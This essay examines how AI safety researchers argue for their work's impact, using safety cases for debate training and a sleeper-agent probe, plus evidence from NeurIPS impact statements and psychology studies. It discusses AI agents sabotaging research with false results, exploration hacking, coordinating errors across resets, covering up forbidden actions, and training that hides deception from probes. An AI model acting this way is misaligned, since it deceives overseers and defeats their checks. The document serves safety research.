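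Outsiders can also write the argument. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) gives a theory of change for each research agenda, usually about a line long and written by the reviewers rather than the researchers. This makes it easy to compare agendas, including those whose papers never explain how the work would help. But like the entries on Nanda's list, a line such as "a detector could expose a deceptive model before release" leaves out the steps of the argument. Refuting the reviewers' theory also might not change the researchers' minds, since they may have had different reasons for doing the work.

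### A safety case for training by debate

A safety case requires the most from its author. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the format's formal beginning to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Several AI companies have promised to produce safety cases or similar documents. In one common notation, claims, arguments and evidence go in separate boxes. Every claim must rest on narrower claims or on evidence, and an argument box explains why these are enough. Toulmin's warrant goes in that argument box. Other boxes hold defeaters, statements that would undermine the case if true.

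*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Debate training rewards two AI systems according to how a human judges their argument. A person who couldn't assess a superhuman system's answer alone might be able to if another superhuman system pointed out the flaws.

The sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The top claim is that it will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. That claim rests on four others:

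1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the company uses the agent, because training continues throughout.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To illustrate the last claim, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and ε is 0.5%, so at most 10 actions are bad. If faking a convincing result takes at least 30 bad actions, the run is safe even if the agent uses all 10 for sabotage. But continued training could make the agent more capable, and if it found a way to fake a convincing result with 8 bad actions, the claim would be false. Buhl and colleagues list this as a defeater. Another defeater is that the agent might coordinate its errors across runs despite the resets.

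The claim that good debaters are mostly right needs a longer argument, because nobody can check all the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. Running this process in full would be impractical, so a real debate follows only one path. The developer must therefore show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process and that the full process is mostly right.

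Debate could give different answers from the full process if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The full process could be wrong if the judges share a bias. It might also miss truths that people know only from long experience and can't defend step by step, such as which experiments are worth running.

Laying out the argument this way exposed several gaps. Buhl and colleagues left one evidence box blank because they had no support for the claim that small changes in the probabilities assigned during a debate would not change its outcome. They left another blank because they had only a hunch that the main obstacle to good play would be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce them. They don't know how to guarantee that a model isn't doing this,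 and they call this a major gap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown that such behavior is possible by deliberately training models to do it.

The open problems fall into five areas: better debate protocols, experiments on how debate works in practice, exploration hacking, settings where a single error could be disastrous, and how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, but another researcher can now pick one of these problems and work on it.

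Some of that work has begun. *An alignment safety case sketch* relied on a debate protocol that had not yet been published, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) described it soon afterward. In the protocol, one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The protocol needs stability to be useful, but an honest estimator can beat a dishonest opponent's false argument without it. The sketch also became the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda. One page of that agenda, *Learning Theory*, asks whether theory can detect when training has converged and whether developers can limit what a system does in the cases where it still errs.

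Even a safety case can leave out the crucial step. Feakins and colleagues at York found an AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case.

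### The probe argument, step by step

The same method works for a single research result. Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents almost perfectly predicted when models deliberately trained to misbehave were about to do so. Concluding from this that the probe would warn us about a deceptive future model requires at least seven premises.

1. The probe responds to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the wording of the prompts.
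2. A model that learned to deceive without anyone planting the habit would produce the same signal.
3. A much more capable model would still produce it.
4. Training has not hidden the signal while leaving the deception in place.
5. Developers can choose an alarm threshold in advance that catches the deception without too many false alarms.
6. The probe is running when the model deceives, and someone takes the alarm seriously.
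7. Nothing else prevents the warning.

Therefore, this probe would warn us about a deceptive future model.

The seventh premise is a placeholder, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest in *Assurance 2.0*. They want the premises of a safety argument to guarantee its conclusion. If the premises don't yet do so, an author adds a claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaves it without evidence as a reminder of the gap.

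| Premise | Evidence so far | Strength | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Responds to misbehaviour | The probe did not separate the prompts in Claude 2, which lacked the planted habit. | Strong | It separates the prompts just as well in other models without the habit. |
| 2. Same signal without planting | No direct test. A similar probe did little better than guessing on trained lies. | Weak | It stays silent on a model that investigators have caught deceiving by other means. |
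| 3. Survives greater capability | Other detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but only on prompted lies. | Moderate for the next model, weak for later ones | The signal disappears along a series of increasingly capable models. |
| 4. Not hidden by training | No test of this probe. | Unknown | The signal fades during training while other tests find as much deception as before. |
| 5. Workable threshold | Apollo Research's probe needed a different threshold for new kinds of lie. | Weak | A threshold chosen on older models misses most deception in a newer one. |
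| 6. Someone acts | Developers can read their own models' activations, but their response is untested. | Partial | In a drill, staff dismiss a true alarm. |
| 7. Nothing else | None. | None | Someone finds another way for the warning to fail. |

More sleeper agents of the same kind would strengthen only the first premise, which already has the most support. Developers may now be able to test the second premise, because recent models have tried to cover up forbidden actions without being trained to. A team could build the same kind of probe for one of those models and see whether it reacts.

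Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They asked separately whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to actual use. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on tasks of this kind, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use.

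An author who can't support all seven premises can claim less.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The probe would warn us about a deceptive future model. | 1 to 7 |
| The probe would warn us if an intruder planted a similar habit in a current model. | 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 |
| The probe predicts the planted misbehaviour in these sleeper agents. | 1 |

The claim about an intruder doesn't depend on how deception works when nobody planted it, or on what happens in more capable models. It still needs the premise about training, because an intruder who knew about the probe could train the model not to trigger the probe. The claim about these sleeper agents doesn't involve an alarm, so it doesn't need premises about a threshold or about anyone responding.

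Another way to claim less is to claim only the weak hope, that the probe is worth running alongside other checks. This requires the same premises, but a modest chance that they all hold is enough because the probe takes little effort to build and run. This is probably the most useful conclusion the present evidence supports.

### Marking the premises that could sink the plan

A full list of premises can be long, and most of them may be safe. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), James Dewar describes a method for deciding which ones to worry about, developed at the research organisation RAND for the US military. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (future events could overturn them). If you plan a romantic dinner, your guest's availability is load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than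 on your spouse's birthday.

For each such assumption, planners prepare a signpost (a warning sign that the assumption is failing), a shaping action to make it more likely to hold, and a hedging action in case it fails. The full conclusion of the probe argument depends on all seven premises. The premise about training is especially vulnerable because developers change their training methods with every model.

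| For the premise that training has not hidden the signal | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Signpost | The probe's alarms become rarer from one model to the next, but other audits find as much deception. |
| Shaping action | The developer never uses the probe to reward or select models during training. |
| Hedging action | The developer keeps a second detector that doesn't read activations. |

Dewar recommends showing the list to someone new and explaining that these are only the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The newcomer may add one that was too obvious for the planners to notice. In 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

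### When the author wants the answer to be yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thinks an argument for safety is the wrong thing to ask for. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety will focus on the evidence for it. This confirmation bias could easily affect a team that has spent a year on a probe and then has to write down why it matters.

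Her main example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reply that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Their point about timing is weaker for AI, where Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, found that safety cases do mostly come at the end. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even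 impossible.

Leveson recommends looking for ways a system could cause an accident instead of arguing that it won't. When independent assessors did this for a new US missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch a missile by mistake that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) keeps the safety case but also recommends studying why the system may be unsafe, and starting early enough to change its design.

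Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues wrote three against parts of DeepMind's safety case and looked for counterexamples to its premises. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. As counterexamples to the premise, the reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

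Neither incident was deliberate, and the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe damage. But the CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which shows that a single change can do severe damage without stealth. DeepMind's safety case had supported the premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

Authors can also test their own evidence by asking how likely they would have been to see it if their claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure of this:

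(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. The measure is near 0 when e gives little or no indication of whether c is true, near 1 when e strongly supports c, and negative when e is evidence against c.

Let c be the premise that unplanted deception would produce the probe's signal. Suppose the probe had a 90% chance of detecting planted misbehaviour if c is true and an 80% chance if c is false. Dividing the difference between these probabilities by their sum gives the near-perfect test result a score of only 0.1/1.7, or 0.06. Now suppose a team plants a harmless habit, such as a different coding style in 2024, and the probe does not flag it. If that result had a 70% chance of occurring when c is true and a 20% chance when c is false, it would score 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. With these invented numbers, the control experiment would provide much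 stronger evidence about future models than the near-perfect test result.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements rather than exact figures in most cases. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried weighing the evidence this way. They found that doing so forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but the resulting scores were not directly useful.

Someone also has to keep track of the objections, called defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard template for recording defeaters, so that reviewers can see each objection and how the safety case's authors dealt with it. For the probe, the doubt about unplanted deception would stay on the record until someone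 tested it.

These remedies help little if nobody has thought the argument through, which is a growing danger now that AI can write a coherent safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever decides to release a model should have to show that they understand the case for releasing it. They would do this by explaining the argument, predicting what would happen if conditions changed, challenging and revising the argument, and listing what they don't understand. The team has designed tests of these abilities for an imaginary robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet.

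## Does being made to write the link down improve the research?

A format gives authors a place to write the missing argument, but writing it could affect the research in three different ways. Suppose a funder asks a team that builds lie detectors to explain why its detector should work on a future AI.

1. The assumption gets stated. The team writes that planted lies must look like purposeful ones inside a model, and other people can now check this.
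2. The team's belief changes. Its members become less confident that the two kinds of lie look alike.
3. The project changes. The team tests the assumption before spending another year on the detector.

Any of these can happen without the others. In Raymond Arnold's planning workshop, participants wrote down the doubtful assumptions their plans relied on, and still gave each assumption about a 70% chance of being true. A team might also lose confidence in an assumption but finish the project anyway because it has promised the funder a detector.

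Most of the evidence comes from outside AI safety. Psychologists have run controlled experiments in which people explain how things work, but mainly with household devices and government policies. A conference and a group of funders have each required researchers to write about the effects of their work, but neither had a comparison group who wrote nothing. None of these studies measured what happens when AI safety researchers have to write a theory of impact.

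### Getting the assumption onto the page

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. Writing a good impact statement requires tracing the steps from a technical result to something people care about, a skill similar to the one needed to write a bridging argument for alignment.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for very theoretical or general work. Statement length and the opt-out rate both varied greatly by field.

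| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

So the rule did produce text, even from three-quarters of the theorists, who could have written just a single sentence. The statements leaned positive, with words similar to "positive" appearing 4.6 times per statement on average and words similar to "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude measure, since a statement can use the word "negative" to deny any negative effects.

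Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. They found that many authors named a technical benefit without connecting it to society. For example, a more robust vision system could keep people safe by reducing errors in self-driving cars, but authors who claimed robustness did not always explain how it would help people. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, and some authors treated it as a benefit without saying what purpose it served.

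Other statements ended with a warning that would fit almost any paper. One team described the benefits of its reinforcement-learning method, then added that any such method might have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". Like the motivating sentence in a safety paper's introduction, this warning didn't depend on the paper's result.

A few authors did trace the steps. One statement explained that most genetic studies use people of European ancestry, so the resulting risk scores are more accurate for them, and using the scores could widen health gaps. A reader can check each of these claims. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted how often topics came up but didn't measure how specific the statements were, so their figures don't show what share of authors reasoned this carefully.

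The conference gave authors little reason to try harder. In a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and respondents saw it as a "burden". The official guidance was short and seemed contradictory. According to one page, a statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but according to another, reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who read both could reasonably conclude that a bland statement was safest.

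In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, saying authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist requires less writing, but it specifically asks whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues caution that one year with light guidance and few examples can't show how well such statements might work.

The experience with debate training suggests that a stricter format can do better. That safety case had to include evidence for every claim, so some of its boxes were left visibly blank. But it was also written by choice, and people who volunteer to look for gaps will probably find more of them than people trying to meet a conference deadline.

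### Changing the author's mind

The NeurIPS analyses examined what authors wrote, not whether writing it changed their beliefs. The best evidence on belief comes from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how things work. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure.

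1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

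People rated their understanding of something lower after they tried to explain it. A later calculation from two of the original studies put the drop at 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would be at about the 31st percentile of the earlier ratings. So most people still thought they understood something.

People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A bridging argument explains a mechanism, so it belongs to the kind of knowledge people overrate most. Training may not help. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which people with degrees overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, a philosophical paper from 2009, argues that the illusion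 could affect scientific thinking too.

Researchers may face extra pressure because they are supposed to know why their work matters. In an earlier study, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overestimated their understanding more on topics they felt they ought to understand. But their 2024 experiment with 255 students found no such direct effect, so the evidence is mixed.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt the usual interpretation, that explaining something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. In the study, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained. In further experiments, trying to explain a zipper made people report knowing less about how snow forms, even though explaining a zipper can't reveal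 gaps in their knowledge of snow.

Part of the drop could also be regression to the mean, a possibility Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who happen to give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. Meyers and colleagues accounted for this in two of their experiments by having a control group copy out a text instead of explaining anything. The control group's ratings also fell, but by less, so explaining does seem to have an effect of its own.

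Researchers gain more from finding their weakest assumption than from becoming less confident in general. Suppose the lie-detector team is 90% sure that planted lies resemble purposeful ones and 70% sure that the signal will persist in larger models, but the evidence supports only 30% for the resemblance and 70% for persistence. If writing the link down makes the team less confident about everything, its estimates might fall to 80% and 60%. Persistence would still look like the weaker assumption, so the team would test that instead of the resemblance. The team would choose the right experiment only if the writing lowered its confidence in the resemblance in particular.

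The drop in confidence may not last. Wilson brought people back after a week and found that explaining devices lowered their ratings of their own understanding again, by more than in the first session, so some of the overconfidence had evidently returned. The effect of writing the link down once, at the start of a three-year project, may therefore have worn off by the time the team decides what to do next.

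### Knowing less without believing less

A researcher who admits to not understanding the link might still be just as confident that the work matters. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested a similar question on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In the first of three experiments, 198 Americans explained how two policies would work, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Those who had stated their opinions beforehand also became slightly more moderate, as their average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3.

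In the second experiment, people who explained how a policy works moderated their opinions of it, but people who listed reasons for their opinions did not. In the third, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

This finding, which would have encouraged anyone who wants researchers to write out mechanisms, did not replicate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second and third experiments with 1,054 people, several times as many as the originals. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists another failed replication,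 by Walker and colleagues (2023), in which people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding into words.

The larger and later studies deserve more weight, so the safest conclusion is that explaining a position makes people feel less knowledgeable but not less committed. Political opinions may be a poor guide to research, though. Someone can support a carbon policy because of their values, whereas the belief that a detector will work on larger models is a factual forecast and should be easier to revise. But a researcher's career may well depend on the detector, which could make that belief harder to give up, while few people have as much at stake in a policy such as a flat tax.

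Asking for reasons could even make matters worse. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. Applicants give that kind of justification when they answer a form question such as "Why is your work important for AI safety?"

Explaining may do more good just before someone hears from an expert. In an earlier study that Meyers and colleagues describe, people tried to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the US economy, and then saw what either professional economists or members of the public thought about it. They revised their opinions more towards the economists' views than towards the public's. People who had not been asked to explain anything showed no such preference. If researchers behave similarly, they should write out the link and then discuss it with a critic, since writing alone may change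 little.

### Changing the project

Funders have more power than conferences to change projects, because they can ask for a statement before the work begins. For years, the UK research councils required every grant application to include a Pathways to Impact statement describing how the research might benefit people outside academia. *Selling Impact* (2016) says that applicants used these statements to specify their impact, "or perhaps more realistically, speculate" about it.

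Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, studied how academics in the UK and Australia regarded impact statements. Their interviewees used words including "lies", "stories", "game-playing" and "bull-dust", according to Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020). Social Science Space attributes this to how hard it usually is for applicants to predict what will happen after a project ends. But applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who writes that a benefit has a 20% chance competes for the same money as someone who writes that it is likely, and a reviewer often can't tell whose forecast is better.

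These interviews show that some applicants wrote things they didn't believe. Those applicants didn't rely on the link they wrote down, so refuting it would not have changed their minds about the project. The interviews don't establish how common this was, and academics who resented the requirement may have described their own statements more harshly than the statements deserved. Pearce and Evans (2018), in *Reconceptualising the rise of impact in academia*, note that Chubb and Watermeyer also found a sense of pragmatism among academics.

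Some projects did change, though not always for the better. Fast Track Impact (2018), a company that trains researchers, reported complaints from academics about the broader push for impact. An archaeologist said that choosing questions to meet a practical need could lead to tedious work that nobody would publish. A psychologist admitted to doing poor research because "I thought that's what they wanted". Fast Track Impact thinks this may reflect a misunderstanding, since assessors had always given more weight to research quality than to impact. If so, researchers can distort their projects to satisfy a rule that hardly affects their chances.

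The pressure also affected work that other people rely on. Pearce and Evans describe research which found that a national assessment of UK universities discouraged studies that seemed less likely to have an impact, such as systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the evidence on a question. AI safety could have the same problem. Repeating someone else's lie-detection experiment on a new model is a good way to test a bridging assumption, but its theory of impact sounds modest compared with that of a new detector.

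In January 2020 the UK government confirmed that it would remove impact sections from grant applications. Research Professional News' *What are the implications of UKRI's altered impact strategy?* reported that many academics on Twitter were delighted, and wondered what a "less tokenistic" replacement would look like. Watermeyer (2020), in *Impact agenda or impact phantom*, saw a chance to abandon the old incentives and agree on something more meaningful with society. The UK ended its requirement in the same year that NeurIPS introduced one, which NeurIPS replaced a year later.

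None of this measured whether the funded research became more useful, which would require comparing it with similar research done without a written statement. The clearest change of direction within AI safety came when Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which the team decided to do after running an experiment rather than after filling in a form.

### What separates a useful account from an invented one

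The wording of the question probably matters most. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people can mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who wants to pair a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and be satisfied with instructions that never mention radio waves. Similarly, a researcher asked "How will your probe help?" can reply that it will warn developers about deceptive models, which describes what the probe is for rather than how it works. It is much harder to answer "What must be true inside a future model for this probe to react to it?" by naming a benefit.

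Asking for steps has the strongest experimental support of anything here, but only as a way to make people aware of how little they understand. We don't yet know whether that awareness leads to better research.

Money clearly affects honesty, but removing it isn't enough, since many NeurIPS statements were vague even though they carried no funding. A funder could instead reward applicants for admitting doubts, for instance by paying for a test of the assumption they consider weakest. *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, a thesis on academics' attitudes to impact, suggests that funders could draw on some existing goodwill. It found that competitive pressure can harm integrity, but also that a sense of responsibility was a key reason academics engaged with impact at all.

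Who reads the account also matters. The NeurIPS organisers invited authors to reflect but didn't make clear how their reflections would be judged, and UK applicants wrote for people deciding whether to fund them. A colleague who knows the field but has no say over funding could ask awkward questions without giving the author a reason to hide anything. The economics experiment somewhat supports using an expert, though its participants were answering a survey and had no project to defend.

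Authors who write the link down after the experiments know what happened, but they can no longer change the project and have every reason to justify it. Writing it beforehand leaves time to change course but requires predicting the future, which UK applicants found artificial. Early writing is much easier when authors are asked for assumptions instead of benefits. Before collecting any data, the lie-detector team can't know whether a company will ever use its detector, but it can say that the detector will work only if planted and purposeful lies look alike.

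In preregistration, scientists record their hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that preregistration and formal modelling are well suited to exposing what scientists only think they understand. Before testing the detector on a new kind of lie, the lie-detector team could record how low a score would count against the link. If the detector then scored that low, the team would find it harder to explain the result away.

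All of these conditions assume that the author does the thinking, but AI can now draft a fluent theory of impact in seconds. The draft would put assumptions in writing, perhaps including some the author had missed, but it could also leave the author more confident and no better informed. Wilson describes experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a made-up phenomenon more highly after hearing that scientists understood it and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy answers from sources such as AI could strengthen the illusion. Since the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding came from struggling to write an explanation themselves, it is probably better for authors to write the first draft and then ask an AI to criticize it.
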